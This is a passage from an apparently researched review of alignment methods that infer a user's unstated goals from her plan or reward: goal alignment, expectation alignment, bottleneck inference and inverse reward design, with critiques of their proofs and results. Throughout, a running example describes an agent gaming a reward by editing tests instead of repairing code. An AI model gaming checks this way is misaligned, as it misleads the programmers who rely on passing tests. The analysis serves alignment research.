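To estimate p, the robot looks for facts that would explain why the user's plan is longer than it needs to be. In the user's model, the robot could make tea in two steps by taking the nearest leaves. She suggested five steps, so she presumably wanted something the shorter plan would not provide. The idea comes from research on recognising people's goals from their actions. *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2010) estimates how likely a goal is by comparing the cost of reaching it with a plan that fits the observed actions and the cost of reaching it with a plan that does not.

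Mechergui and Sreedharan compare the length of the user's plan, C(π^H), with C(f), the length of the best plan in her model for achieving the specified goal and fact f together:

p(f) ∝ exp(−β × |C(π^H) − C(f)|)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β is the reliability measure from noisy-rational choice. The closer C(f) comes to the length of her plan, the better f explains the plan. The table applies the formula to the tea example with invented plan lengths and β = 1.

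| Extra fact | Best plan in the user's model | Difference from her 5 steps | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tea has good leaves in it | 5 steps | 0 | 1.00 |
| The robot has climbed the ladder | 5 steps | 0 | 1.00 |
| The ladder is next to the cupboard | 4 steps | 1 | 0.37 |
| The ladder is in the kitchen | 3 steps | 2 | 0.14 |
| The tea has water in it | 2 steps | 3 | 0.05 |

The user could have chosen the long plan because she wants good leaves or because she wants the robot to climb. Both explanations fit equally well, because in her model the robot can't get the leaves without climbing. The formula therefore can't distinguish her goal from the only way she sees to achieve it.

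Water ranks last, although she would certainly object to tea without it. In her model every way of making tea uses water, so wanting water does not explain any extra steps. The formula therefore gives the lowest weight to the conditions that a user takes for granted, which makes p a poor guide to how much she cares about them. This does not make the method unsafe, because the robot keeps trying to achieve every fact that she has not told it to ignore.

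The weights also treat each fact separately. If a long plan serves two unstated wishes at once, neither may explain its full length.

To rank the questions, the robot needs actual probabilities, not just relative weights. Suppose it halves the weights, so that the climb has a probability of 0.5. Suppose also that it can achieve everything in the imagined state except the climb, using the grabber to reach the leaves. A question about the climb then has the highest possible value, because either answer settles the matter:

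0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1

If the user cares about the climb, the robot can't satisfy her, and if she does not, it can achieve everything else.

Questions about other facts leave the climb unresolved. Calculating their exact value would mean testing every combination of facts that might make up the goal, which comes to more than a million combinations for 20 unstated facts. Mechergui and Sreedharan use a cheaper estimate, which multiplies the probabilities of the facts that stand in the robot's way. Here that is only the climb, so asking about good leaves has a value of

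0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5

The robot should therefore ask about the climb first. If the user says she doesn't care about it, the robot can stop asking and start work. It will fetch the ladder, put it next to the cupboard, leave it there and use the grabber to get the leaves. It moves the ladder because the ladder's position is still on its list and nobody has told it to drop that item.

Mechergui and Sreedharan's results for the tea example are hard to reconcile with this calculation. The researchers also report that the climb is the only obstacle, yet their program asked 4.2 questions on average over ten runs, with a maximum of 8. If there were eight facts to ask about, asking in random order would take 4.5 questions on average to reach the one that matters. The program may have asked in an arbitrary order because it used the weights directly as probabilities, which would give the climb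 a probability of 1 and every question a value of 1.

Mechergui and Sreedharan used a slightly different method in an earlier conference abstract, from 2023. They assumed that if the robot could achieve a fact separately, it could also achieve it together with any other facts in a goal. This assumption fails for a robot with one hand, which can hold the cup or have its hand free but can't do both. The AAAI version takes into account which facts the robot can't achieve together. Its estimate is guaranteed to be a lower bound only if the facts' probabilities are independent of one another.

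### How hard the problem is to compute

Mechergui and Sreedharan prove that goal alignment is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows moderately with the size of the problem, with no limit on time. A fast method for solving any PSPACE-hard problem would also give a fast method for every problem in the class, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

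The proof builds on *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994), which showed that classical planning is among the hardest problems in this class. Any planning problem can be turned into a goal alignment problem. The robot is given the planning problem's actions, starting state and goal, and the user believes that the robot has a magic action that needs no preparation and makes the whole goal true at once. Her plan is to use the magic action. The robot does not have it, so it must find its own plan, which it can do only if the original planning problem has a solution. A fast algorithm for goal alignment could therefore be used to solve any planning problem quickly.

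Mechergui and Sreedharan take this as evidence that a hard problem remains even without reward functions. They are right, but the difficulty in the proof comes entirely from planning. The robot may ask as many questions as there are facts, so learning what the user wants is not the obstacle. The result also describes the worst case, and planners solve many practical problems quickly. We can infer little from it about how hard it is to learn a person's goal.

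The method requires a lot of planning, because the robot needs a best plan for each fact it might ask about. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) adapted a similar approach as a benchmark. The benchmark estimated a plan's likelihood using the plan's length, the best plan for each possible goal, and a noise setting. It was very accurate but took up to 30 times as long as the paper's proposed method.

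### Results on standard planning problems

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested their algorithm on 25 problems from the International Planning Competition, five from each of five domains. In Blocksworld a robot hand stacks blocks, while the other domains involve driving trucks, running lifts, delivering packages and operating planetary rovers. They removed one fact at random from each problem's goal and gave the robot the rest. To create the user's false beliefs, they randomly deleted preconditions and delete effects (the effects that make facts false) from the robot's model. They ran the algorithm ten times on each problem and compared the number of questions it asked with the number needed to ask about every unstated fact.

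| Domain | Problems that needed no questions | Unstated facts per problem | Average number of questions in the other problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 0 of 5 | 3 to 8 | 2.6 to 7.3 |
| Driverlog | 4 of 5 | 21 to 26 | 14.1 of a possible 23 |
| Elevators | 3 of 5 | 24 or 25 | 14 of 25, and 6.7 of 24 |
| Logistics | 2 of 5 | 12 or 13 | 9.8 to 10.8 of 12 |
| Rover | 4 of 5 | 42 to 69 | 29.3 of 55 |

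The algorithm needed no questions in 13 of the 25 problems. In those cases the robot could achieve everything in the state the user imagined, so it never had to find out which parts she wanted. Modelling her beliefs helped because the robot could not otherwise have known what she imagined, but the robot still had not identified her goal. For example, a robot that could climb would make the tea as she pictured it and leave the ladder by the cupboard, whether or not she wanted it there.

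In the other 12 problems, the average numbers of questions add up to 121 out of a possible 192, or 63 per cent. The method saved the least in Blocksworld, where it still needed 26 questions out of 29. Mechergui and Sreedharan suggest that the method works best when there are many facts, and that Blocksworld has too few. This is probably not the full explanation, because two Logistics problems with 13 unstated facts needed no questions, while three with 12 needed about ten each. Whether the robot can achieve the whole imagined state seems to matter more than how large that state is.

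It is also unclear whether ranking the questions helped. The algorithm was compared only with asking about everything, and even a random order would usually do better than that, because the robot can stop asking once nothing blocks the problem. If a single unwanted fact blocked the hardest Rover problem, asking in random order would take 28 questions on average, while the algorithm took 29.3. Mechergui and Sreedharan do not report how many facts blocked each problem, so this does not show that the ranking failed, but they would need to test a random order to show that it worked. One entry in their results must also be wrong, because it gives an average of 3.8 questions over ten runs with no variation between runs, and every run has a whole number of questions.

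Most of the problems without questions took about a second to solve, and the slowest problem took 35 seconds. Mechergui and Sreedharan consider this fast enough for use with people, but they tested it only with a simulated user. The program looked up each answer in the original goal, so this user never misunderstood a question or lost patience. A real person might not answer 29 questions about a simple errand.

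The simulated false beliefs were also limited. Deleting a precondition makes an action seem easier to take, and removing a delete effect makes it seem to have fewer consequences, so the simulated users never expected too little of the robot, as some users in the previous section did. The robot also had an exact copy of each user's beliefs, which no real system would have. If it wrongly thought she believed the poor leaves were on the top shelf, running her plan under that belief would produce tea with poor leaves, and the robot might serve it without asking.

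### Giving the problem to language models

If a language model could work out a user's goal from her plan, some of this machinery might be unnecessary. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) tested this with 500 generated planning problems in five domains. The simulated users had false beliefs about the starting situation but not about the robot's actions, and the robot's goal lacked between one and five of the facts they wanted to be true. Each language model received the user's plan and both versions of the problem, and its answer counted as correct only if it named every fact in the user's true goal and no others.

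None of the models asked a question unless told to, but this is weak evidence about how they would treat a real user, because the prompt was a direct request for the goal. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, named the complete goal in 52 per cent of the rover problems but only 12 per cent of the satellite problems.

Sikes and Sreedharan then told the models to write questions, which another language model answered while playing the user. When the wording was otherwise the same, Gemma-4-26B improved from 13 to 42 per cent in Blocksworld. Qwen also improved there, but it did worse in the other four domains, including a drop from 52 to 37 per cent on the rover problems. Both models added unwanted facts to their answers more often after asking questions.

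The simulated user may account for part of this. It sometimes listed the whole goal, which left nothing to work out, and sometimes gave false information. Sikes and Sreedharan used a simulated user because they considered experiments with people too expensive. They tested only open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, and two of the models did not finish many of their runs. The results may not hold for stronger systems.

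The language models also had a harder task than the planning algorithm, because an unwanted fact made their answer wrong, while the algorithm could include such a fact in its plan and still count as successful. The algorithm's higher success rate therefore does not show that it is better at working out what people want. A fair comparison would give both the same problems and check whether the resulting plans satisfied the user, including whether they had side effects she would object to.

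## Reading a reward function as a sign of expected behaviour

Goal alignment needs a plan from the user, but many people give an agent only an objective. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan study a user who supplies only a reward function. They assume that she chose it because she believed it would produce a behaviour she had in mind. An agent that knows her beliefs can work out what her reward would lead to if those beliefs were true, then look for a way to achieve the same results in the real situation. The agent treats the reward as evidence of what she expected and does not have to maximise it.

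### Describing behaviour by visits to states

The agent needs a description of her expectations that makes sense in both her model and its own. A list of actions would not do, because the same action may have different effects in the two models. Mechergui and Sreedharan instead measure how often a policy visits each state, and they count later visits for less. They call this measure the occupancy frequency:

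x^π(s) = P₀(s) + γ × P₁(s) + γ² × P₂(s) + …

Here P₁(s) is the probability that an agent following policy π is in state s after one step, P₂(s) the probability after two steps, and so on. The discount factor is γ.

In the billing case, γ was 0.9 and each attempt to repair the code succeeded with probability 0.6. If the agent keeps trying until it succeeds, "tests failing" has a frequency of 1 / (1 − 0.4 × 0.9), or about 1.56, and "tests edited" has a frequency of 0. Each attempt earns 6 points on average, so the total is 1.56 × 6, or about 9.4, as before. The total reward of any policy is likewise a weighted sum of frequencies.

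Mechergui and Sreedharan define the frequencies as numbers between 0 and 1, but their equations allow larger values. In them, the frequencies of all states add up to 1 / (1 − γ), which is 10 here, so each must be divided by 10 to give a share of the total. This scaling affects expectations about how often the agent visits a state, but not about whether it visits it at all.

An expectation set is a list of conditions on these frequencies. Each condition has three parts, (S_e, O, k), where S_e is a set of states, O is a relation such as "equals" or "is more than", and k is a number. The combined frequency of the states in S_e must stand in that relation to k. The programmer's set would include:

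({tests edited}, =, 0) and ({code repaired}, >, 0)

Researchers use such a list to write down expectations that the user may hold in some other form. She could in principle write out the list instead of a reward function, but it might be far longer, and she would still leave out states that she thinks the agent can't reach.

The condition "more than 0" is so weak that a policy with a one per cent chance of ever repairing the code would meet it. A higher value of k would make the condition stricter, but the agent would then have to find out what value the user had in mind.

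### When a reward is misspecified

The user judges a reward by the policies she thinks the agent might choose. Mechergui and Sreedharan write these as P^H(D^H, R), the policies that she predicts for reward R in her model of the domain. The reward is human-sufficient if all of them would meet her expectations, as she sees it:

for every π in P^H(D^H, R) and every e in E^H, π satisfies e in D^H

E^H is the programmer's expectation set, and e is one condition in it. Her reward of 10 points for passing the tests is human-sufficient because she thinks the agent can pass them only by repairing the code.

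A human-sufficient reward is misspecified if it can lead the real agent to disappoint her. One bad policy is enough, provided it is among the best available:

for some π that is optimal for (D^R, R) and some e in E^H, π does not satisfy e in D^R

The programmer's reward is misspecified because the agent earns more by editing the tests than by repairing the code. If both policies earned the same, the reward would still be misspecified, because the agent might choose either.

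The agent should look for an expectation-aligned policy, which meets all her expectations in the agent's own model:

for every e in E^H, π satisfies e in D^R

This definition doesn't require the policy to earn the most reward. Repairing the code is expectation-aligned even though it earns slightly less. If no expectation-aligned policy exists, the agent should recognise that and report it.

### Whether there is a true reward

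Mechergui and Sreedharan's Theorem 1 holds that for some tasks no reward is both human-sufficient and free of misspecification. They therefore reject the idea that every faulty reward has a correct version that the agent should find. Their proof uses an example in which an agent can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one, and the agent can do nothing more after it arrives. The supervisor wants the safe state but believes that each switch does what the other does.

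| | Left switch | Right switch |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's model | Safe | Unsafe |
| Agent's model | Unsafe | Safe |

No reward can both be acceptable to the supervisor and lead the agent to the safe state. The supervisor will only accept a reward that makes pressing the left switch worth more than pressing the right one, but the agent will only reach the safe state if pressing the right switch is worth more.

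The proof works only because the supervisor in this example can reward nothing but switch presses. Mechergui and Sreedharan define a reward as a number for taking an action in a state, and the end states have no actions. If the supervisor could give 1 point for being in the safe state, the same reward would suit both models. She would expect the agent to press the left switch, and it would press the right one, but it would still reach the state she wanted. In their experiments, Mechergui and Sreedharan attach rewards to states alone, so the example does not apply there.

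The restriction also creates a problem for their own definitions. They calculate how often an agent visits a state by adding up how often it takes each action there. A state without actions always gets a total of 0, so even the correct switch would not meet the expectation of reaching the safe state. Letting the agent wait in the end states would fix this, but the supervisor could then reward waiting in the safe one.

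*Handling Reward Misspecification in the Presence of Expectation Mismatch* (Sreedharan and Mechergui, 2024), an earlier version of the same paper, sketches a different proof. The user would accept the agent visiting either of two groups of states. In her model, visiting the second group risks slipping into forbidden states, while in the agent's model the first group carries that risk. The sketch suggests that she would have to reward one group in her model and the other in the agent's. In simple cases of this kind, though, she could reward both groups equally and heavily penalize the forbidden states, and the agent would choose the safe group in either model.

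A similar reward works for any task with one state to reach and any number of states to avoid. It gives 1 point for each step in the goal state, a large penalty for each forbidden state, and nothing elsewhere. A policy that reaches the goal and avoids the forbidden states earns a positive total. A policy that never reaches the goal earns at most 0, and one that risks a forbidden state earns a negative total if the penalty is large enough. If the task is possible in both models, this reward is therefore human-sufficient and not misspecified. All the test problems in *Expectation Alignment* have one goal state and some forbidden ones, so every problem that is possible in both models has such a reward.

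Theorem 1 still holds for some tasks when rewards attach to states. Suppose a user wants a robot to visit rooms A and B. She believes that the entrance leads to A and that A leads to B, but the real order is B and then A. In each room the robot can stay or move on, and the last room has no exit. In her model, B must be worth more than A, or the robot could do just as well by stopping in A. In the robot's model, A must be worth more than B for the same reason. No reward on states satisfies both conditions, although a reward for the action of moving on would. The theorem also holds whenever the agent can't do what the user expects, but this case is less interesting.

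Even a designer with perfect knowledge can have trouble expressing a task as a reward. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that no Markov reward can express certain tasks. In one counterexample, also discussed in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023), the designer wants an agent to take different actions in two states and doesn't mind which action goes with which state. A reward that makes both arrangements optimal must make both actions equally good in each state, so taking the same action in both states is also optimal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) describes later work that resolved one of the counterexamples by constructing new states. Expectation alignment is less demanding because it allows some acceptable policies to be suboptimal, as long as every optimal policy is acceptable. Mechergui and Sreedharan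 consider users who don't know the environment precisely, a case that Abel and colleagues left to future research.

A single reward that fits both models exists for a large class of ordinary tasks, so they go too far in concluding from Theorem 1 that methods which look for one, such as inverse reward design, are ruled out. But the user may have no reason to write that reward. A penalty of 100 points for edited tests would have fixed the programmer's reward, but in her model it would have changed nothing, because she thought the agent could not edit them. Her reward is therefore unreliable as evidence about states she believes the agent cannot reach.

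### Working out what to visit and what to avoid

Mechergui and Sreedharan develop an algorithm for users who want the agent to reach some states and stay out of others. They assume that the agent knows D^H and that the user expects a policy that is optimal in it. If she accepts every such policy, none of them can enter a state that she wants to avoid, and all of them must visit each state that she wants the agent to reach. This gives the agent two lists of candidates:

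- States to avoid: those that no optimal policy in her model ever visits.
- States to reach: those that every optimal policy in her model visits.

Both lists may include states she doesn't care about, but they can't leave out any that she does. They have the same role as the imagined final state in goal alignment.

Looking for the highest and lowest numbers in her reward function would be simpler but less reliable. Booth and colleagues found that people also use rewards to steer an agent towards a particular way of doing the task, so a state with a high reward may be only an intermediate step. People may also give no number to a state they consider inevitable or impossible.

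In the programmer's model, the only optimal policy is to repair the code. The states to reach are "tests failing" and "code repaired", and the state to avoid is "tests edited". In its own model, the agent can reach the first two states and avoid the third by repairing the code, so it does that without asking anything.

When no policy can respect both lists, the agent must ask the user about the states in conflict, with questions such as "do I need to avoid this state?" or "do I need to visit this state?" If she says yes, the agent treats the condition as fixed, and if she says no, it drops the state from the list. It then looks for a policy again, and repeats this until it finds one that respects everything left on the lists or the fixed conditions make that impossible.

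The algorithm considers each state separately, which can go wrong when the user would accept either of two outcomes. Suppose the faulty calculation is in a library that several programs share, but the programmer thinks it is in the billing module. The algorithm lists "billing module repaired" as a state to reach, though the agent can't reach it, and "shared library repaired" as a state to avoid, because she never expected it. When the agent asks, she truthfully says that it need not reach the first or avoid the second. Nothing on the lists now requires a repair, so the agent could leave the tests failing. The definition of an expectation set allows for a condition such as "reach at least one of these two states", but the algorithm uses only conditions on single states.

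It also leaves out the user who wrongly predicts how the agent will pursue a reward. The general definitions cover her, because P^H can contain any policies she predicts, but the algorithm assumes that the policies she predicts are optimal. One example is the invented expert whose reward made never eating the best policy in the food-and-water task. Her model of the domain is correct, so the algorithm would put every state where the agent is fed on the list of states to avoid. The agent would then stay hungry and have no reason to ask her about it.

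In an appendix, Sreedharan and Mechergui partly relax this assumption with the noisy-rational model, in which the user may expect any policy whose value is high enough. A state goes on the list to avoid if at least one of these policies avoids it, and on the list to reach if at least one visits it. This makes the lists much longer. In an open 12 by 12 grid with a robot in one corner and its goal in the opposite one, each of the other 142 cells is on some of the 705,432 shortest routes but not on others. The noisy version therefore puts all 142 on both lists, whereas the original puts them on neither. The agent can't both visit and avoid a cell, so it has to ask. The experiments do not cover the noisy version.

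### The linear programs

To build the lists and find a policy, the agent solves a series of linear programs. A linear program looks for the numbers that make a weighted sum as large as possible, within limits that are also weighted sums. The unknown numbers here are x(s, a), the frequency with which the agent takes action a in state s. One rule applies throughout:

visits to s = 1 if the agent starts in s (otherwise 0) + γ × arrivals in s from all states

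This rules out combinations of frequencies that no policy could produce. The agent then proceeds in four steps:

1. It finds the highest total reward possible in the user's model.
2. For each state, it keeps the total reward at that level and looks for the policy that visits the state most. If even this policy never does, the state goes on the list to avoid.
3. For each state, it keeps the total reward at that level and forbids any visit. If no policy remains, every optimal policy visits the state, so it goes on the list to reach.
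4. In its own model, it looks for a policy that respects both lists, with a penalty for each state on which it falls short.

For a 12 by 12 grid with one state per cell, the first three steps take 289 programs. In the fourth step, the penalty for visiting a state on the list to avoid equals that state's occupancy frequency. If every penalty is 0, the agent adopts the policy. Otherwise, it asks about the states with positive penalties.

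Because the penalties count discounted visits, the program doesn't minimise the number of questions. Suppose one route passes through a single unwanted state after one step, and another passes through two after 10 and 11 steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first route has a penalty of 0.9 and the second 0.35 + 0.31 = 0.66. The agent prefers the second route and asks two questions where one might have been enough.

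As printed, the fourth program also contains a more serious error. Each state on the list to reach has the constraint

x(s) + d ≥ 0

where d is the penalty for missing the state. Neither number can be negative, so every policy satisfies the constraint with d = 0. An agent that never left its starting point would incur no penalty for failing to reach the goal. The constraint for states that the user has confirmed as goals, x(s) ≥ 0, is just as empty. The published NeurIPS version and the earlier version both contain these constraints.

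The constraint should require a positive number of visits, unless the agent pays a penalty:

x(s) + d ≥ ε

For confirmed goals, x(s) itself must be at least ε. Linear programs can't use the condition "more than 0" directly, because there is no smallest positive number, so the designers have to choose ε. It must be smaller than the frequency of any visit that ought to count. In a 12 by 12 grid, the opposite corner is 22 steps away, and with a discount factor of 0.9 a single visit there has a frequency of about 0.098. If ε were 0.1, the program would count that visit as a failure. If ε is very small, missing a goal adds at most ε to the penalty, while passing through an unwanted state may add much more. The agent would then tend to give up its goals first, and ask about those, unless the designers gave missed goals a larger weight.

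The error may be only in the printed equations. In most grids an agent can move back and forth near its starting point, or push against a wall, without entering a state on the list to avoid, so under the printed program it would rarely have to ask anything. In the experiments, however, the average was never below 1.4 questions, so they probably used a constraint that required the agent to reach its goal. The first version had another error. Its constraint for keeping the total reward at its maximum set visits equal to reward. The published version corrects this in the second step but not fully in the third.

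### Results on grid worlds

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm on five kinds of grid, each in four sizes from 3 by 3 to 12 by 12. In every problem, the user wanted the agent to reach one state and avoid some randomly chosen others, and her model of the grid differed slightly from the real one.

| Grid | What the user gets wrong | Average questions, by size | Average expectations violated by the comparison method |
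|---|---|---|---|
| Walkway | She doesn't know about a moving walkway | 2.2 to 14.25 | 1.6 to 3.6 |
| Obstacles | Information about the obstacles | 2.4 to 11.75 | 1.4 to 6 |
| Four rooms | Which doors the robot may use | 1.4 to 4.44 | 1 to 1.42 |
| Puddle | Where the different kinds of terrain are | 2.44 to 5 | 0.9 to 1.3 |
| Maze | Which paths are open | 1.66 to 7.5 | 1 to 1.46 |

The average number of questions was between 2 and 18 per cent of the number of cells. Mechergui and Sreedharan regard this as a large reduction, but they are comparing it with an agent that asks about every state. As with goal alignment, they did not test an agent that asks about conflicting states in random order, so it is unknown how much the linear programs contribute to the reduction. The results also varied considerably between problems of the same size. On the 9 by 9 walkway grid, for example, the average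 was 4.5 questions with a standard deviation of 4.8.

The paper reports five random problems for each size, but 14.25 and 1.66 can't be averages of five whole numbers, so some sizes must have had a different number of problems or runs.

The method took less than four minutes on the largest grids, which had 144 cells. That is acceptable for a robot that plans an errand in advance, but these grids are tiny. Even a modest software project would have vastly more states, and the method has to test each one twice.

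The first comparison method, minimax-regret querying, asks the user about possible side effects. It solved none of the problems within 30 minutes, because the number of policies it had to calculate grows exponentially. Mechergui and Sreedharan had marked every feature of the grid as unknown, which leaves the most combinations to consider. The result shows that their method is faster under those conditions, but not that it asks fewer questions, since minimax-regret querying never finished.

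The second was a simplified form of inverse reward design, a method that treats the specified reward as evidence about the true one. The full method calculates the probability of each of many possible rewards, a step Mechergui and Sreedharan skipped as too computationally demanding. Instead, they took the two lists from their own algorithm, gave a high reward to every state on the list to reach and a negative one to every state on the list to avoid, and let the agent maximise the total. The violations in the table come from this substitute. They depend partly on the size of the chosen rewards, since an agent will cross an unwanted state if the reward beyond it outweighs the penalty. The substitute also had no way to query the user, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of using a different method from the effect of getting the user's answers.

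Mechergui and Sreedharan do not report how many expectations their own algorithm violated, because they consider it guaranteed to violate none. The guarantee assumes that the agent's model of the user and its own model are both right, and that the user answers every question correctly. In the experiments, the agent was given the correct user model, and a program looked up the answers. An agent that reports "no solution" also violates no expectations, and the published results do not show how often that happened.

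In the billing case, the result depends heavily on the first assumption. Suppose the agent wrongly thinks the programmer knows that it can edit the tests. Editing is then the optimal policy in the model it attributes to her, so the algorithm treats "tests edited" as a state to reach and "code repaired" as a state to avoid. The agent edits the tests without asking, even though every step of the algorithm has worked as designed.

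### Allowing for several possible user models

A later paper, *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, including Sreedharan, 2025), drops the assumption that the agent knows exactly what the user believes and gives it a set of models the user might have. In the paper's example, a tourist asks for a route to an art museum. She doesn't know the city has a metro, so she assumes she will cross the river and walk through the centre. She may want to see both, but she doesn't mention them because she thinks every route includes them. The agent plans a journey by metro, and she sees neither.

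Tulli and colleagues look for bottleneck states, which every possible route from the start to the goal must pass through. To test a state, the agent puts a large penalty on it and a small reward on the goal. If the best policy still has a positive value, some route avoids the state, so it is not a bottleneck. The test depends on which moves are possible, not how likely they are, so even an infinite set of user models reduces to a finite number of cases. The agent collects the bottlenecks from all these cases and treats each one as something the user might want.

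The bottleneck method's list is narrower than the one in expectation alignment, which includes every state that all *optimal* policies visit. Suppose the shortest walk to the museum crosses a market square, but a longer road goes round it. A tourist who expects the shortest walk also expects to cross the square, so expectation alignment would list it. The bottleneck method would not, because the longer road also reaches the museum. The method also has no list of states to avoid, so it doesn't prevent an agent from reaching every landmark through somewhere the user would never want to go.

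The agent then works out which combinations of bottlenecks it can visit in its own model and plans its questions to minimise the expected number it has to ask. It first asks about any bottleneck it can't reach, because it can't guarantee that it will satisfy the user until it knows whether she cares about that one. When planning, it assumes that yes and no are equally likely answers.

On 4 by 4 grids the agent asked between 2.0 and 3.3 questions on average, compared with 3.7 to 4.8 when it asked about every bottleneck. On 8 by 8 grids, in three of the four environments, it asked 3.2 questions, compared with 11.6 when it asked about every bottleneck. In the fourth, a grid divided into four rooms, it asked no fewer questions. Each average comes from only three trials, and several of the differences on 6 by 6 grids were too small to rule out chance. The users were again simulated, and Tulli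 and colleagues list studies with people as one of their immediate next steps.

They point out that an agent with no knowledge of the user could in principle start from every model she might have. But every state would then become a candidate, because for any state there is some imaginable layout in which every route passes through it. The agent needs some evidence about what the user believes before it can infer anything from her silence.

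## Whether inferring a hidden reward already solves the problem

An older line of research holds that the agent should stay uncertain about what the user wants and treat everything she says or does as evidence, without separately modeling how she sees the agent. An instruction to "make the tests pass" would make some wishes more likely and others less likely, and the agent would ask or hold back if too many remained plausible. If this is enough, designers can avoid the difficult work of finding out what users believe about the agent.

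### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) described value alignment as a game between a person and a robot, now usually called an assistance game. The game was meant to improve on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a robot watches a person and infers the reward that would explain her behaviour. A robot that adopted the reward of someone making coffee would try to get coffee for itself. Inverse reinforcement learning also assumes that the person acts as if she were alone, but making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach anyone else to make it.

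The game has five steps:

1. Chance picks a starting state and a reward, using probabilities that both players know.
2. The person learns the reward, but the robot does not.
3. Both players see the current state and choose an action.
4. Both score the same number of points, according to the person's reward, and see what the other did.
5. The state changes, and they repeat the last three steps.

The robot can score well only by finding out what the person wants, so it has a reason to learn and she has a reason to teach it. In one example, the person first makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1.

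Suppose θ is 0.49, so that she slightly prefers staples. If she makes two staples, the robot concludes that she prefers them and makes 90 more, for a total value of 92 × 0.51, or about 46.9. If she makes one of each, she gives up 0.02 points on her own items, but the robot makes 50 of each and the total value is 51. In the best joint strategy, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 and 0.55).

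To choose well, she has to know what the robot can make and how it will interpret her choice. She also needs to know which rewards it considers possible and what probability it assigns to each. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate the best result the two can achieve if they coordinate perfectly before she learns her reward. They acknowledge that programming both players to follow such a strategy is "clearly infeasible in reality".

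Now suppose she wrongly believes that the robot can make only one kind of item per batch. She has no reason to signal that she values the two almost equally, so she makes two staples. The robot assumes that she knows its abilities and concludes that θ is below 0.45, when it is 0.49. A robot that knew about her mistake would conclude only that θ is below 0.5, and would still make 90 staples. Modelling her belief corrects the inference, but her choice still doesn't reveal how close θ is to 0.5. To find out, the robot would have to ask her, or explain to her what it can do.

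### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies the same idea to people who write reward functions. In its example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass where it can. She pictures lawns and dirt paths but never thinks of lava. On that terrain, a reward that penalises lava leads to the same behaviour as one that ignores it, so the robot can't infer from her leaving lava out whether she minds it.

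The agent treats the reward she wrote, r̃, as evidence about the reward she really wants to maximise, r:

P(r | r̃) ∝ P(r) × exp(β × V(r̃, r)) / Z(r)

P(r) is the probability of r before the agent sees what she wrote. V(r̃, r) is the score under r of the behaviour she expects r̃ to produce in the environment she has in mind. As before, β measures how reliably she chooses the better option. Z(r) is the sum of exp(β × V) over all the rewards she could have written.

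Suppose Alice can either include a penalty for crossing grass, which makes the robot take the path around it, or leave the penalty out, which makes the robot go straight across.

| | Robot goes round | Robot crosses the grass |
|---|---|---|
| Value if she minds grass | 2 | 0 |
| Value if she doesn't mind | 1 | 2 |

With β = 1, an Alice who minds grass includes the penalty with probability 7.39 / (7.39 + 1), or 88 per cent. An Alice who doesn't mind grass includes it with probability 2.72 / (2.72 + 7.39), or 27 per cent. If the two were equally likely at first and she includes the penalty, the probability that she minds grass rises to 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27), or about 77 per cent. The probability that she minds lava does not change.

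The robot then plans for the worst of the rewards that remain plausible, so it keeps away from lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on simulated maps. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps were 5 per cent lava. The robot drove into lava less often than one that followed the written reward literally, even when it had no category for lava. It did less well when a classifier first sorted the terrain into the three familiar types. The researchers generated the written rewards themselves, so the experiment did not test how real designers make mistakes. They also point out that a robot this cautious would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as lava.

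### The designer's forecast

The formula already contains a belief about the agent. To calculate V, the agent needs to know what Alice expected the robot to do, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define as the designer's own model of the robot. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), which builds on the method, treats the robot's policy and the set of rewards the designer could have written as known to the agent. Inverse reward design therefore allows for a designer who fails to foresee lava, but not for one who wrongly predicts how the robot will behave on an ordinary lawn.

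That assumption is reasonable for an engineer who trains a robot on a lawn and watches what it does, but harder to defend for someone who types an instruction and never sees the agent at work. Suppose Alice minds the robot driving on grass but thinks its wheels can't cross it. She expects the robot to go round the grass whichever reward she writes, so she leaves out the penalty. An agent that assumes she knows the wheels can cross grass puts the probability that she minds at 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.73), or 14 per cent. If it used her actual forecast, it would treat both rewards as equally good to her whether or not she minded, and the probability would stay at 50 per cent.

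An agent that maximised its expected reward would cross the lawn at 14 per cent. One that planned for the worst plausible case might still go round, because 14 per cent is not negligible. Caution can therefore make up for some errors in the user model, but a cautious agent also avoids many things the user would have liked.

The agent could also use the lawn as Alice imagines it, including her false beliefs about the wheels, as the environment in the formula. It would then infer her reward from what she believed and pursue it in the real garden. The mathematics allows this, and it often gives the right result when the reward concerns outcomes rather than particular actions. Neither Mechergui and Sreedharan's theorem nor their test of a simplified substitute rules out this version of the method.

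### Literal and pedagogic people

A person who knows that a robot is learning from her may act differently from one who is just doing the task. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) calls the first person pedagogic and the second literal. A literal robot assumes that the person is literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes that she is trying to teach a literal robot.

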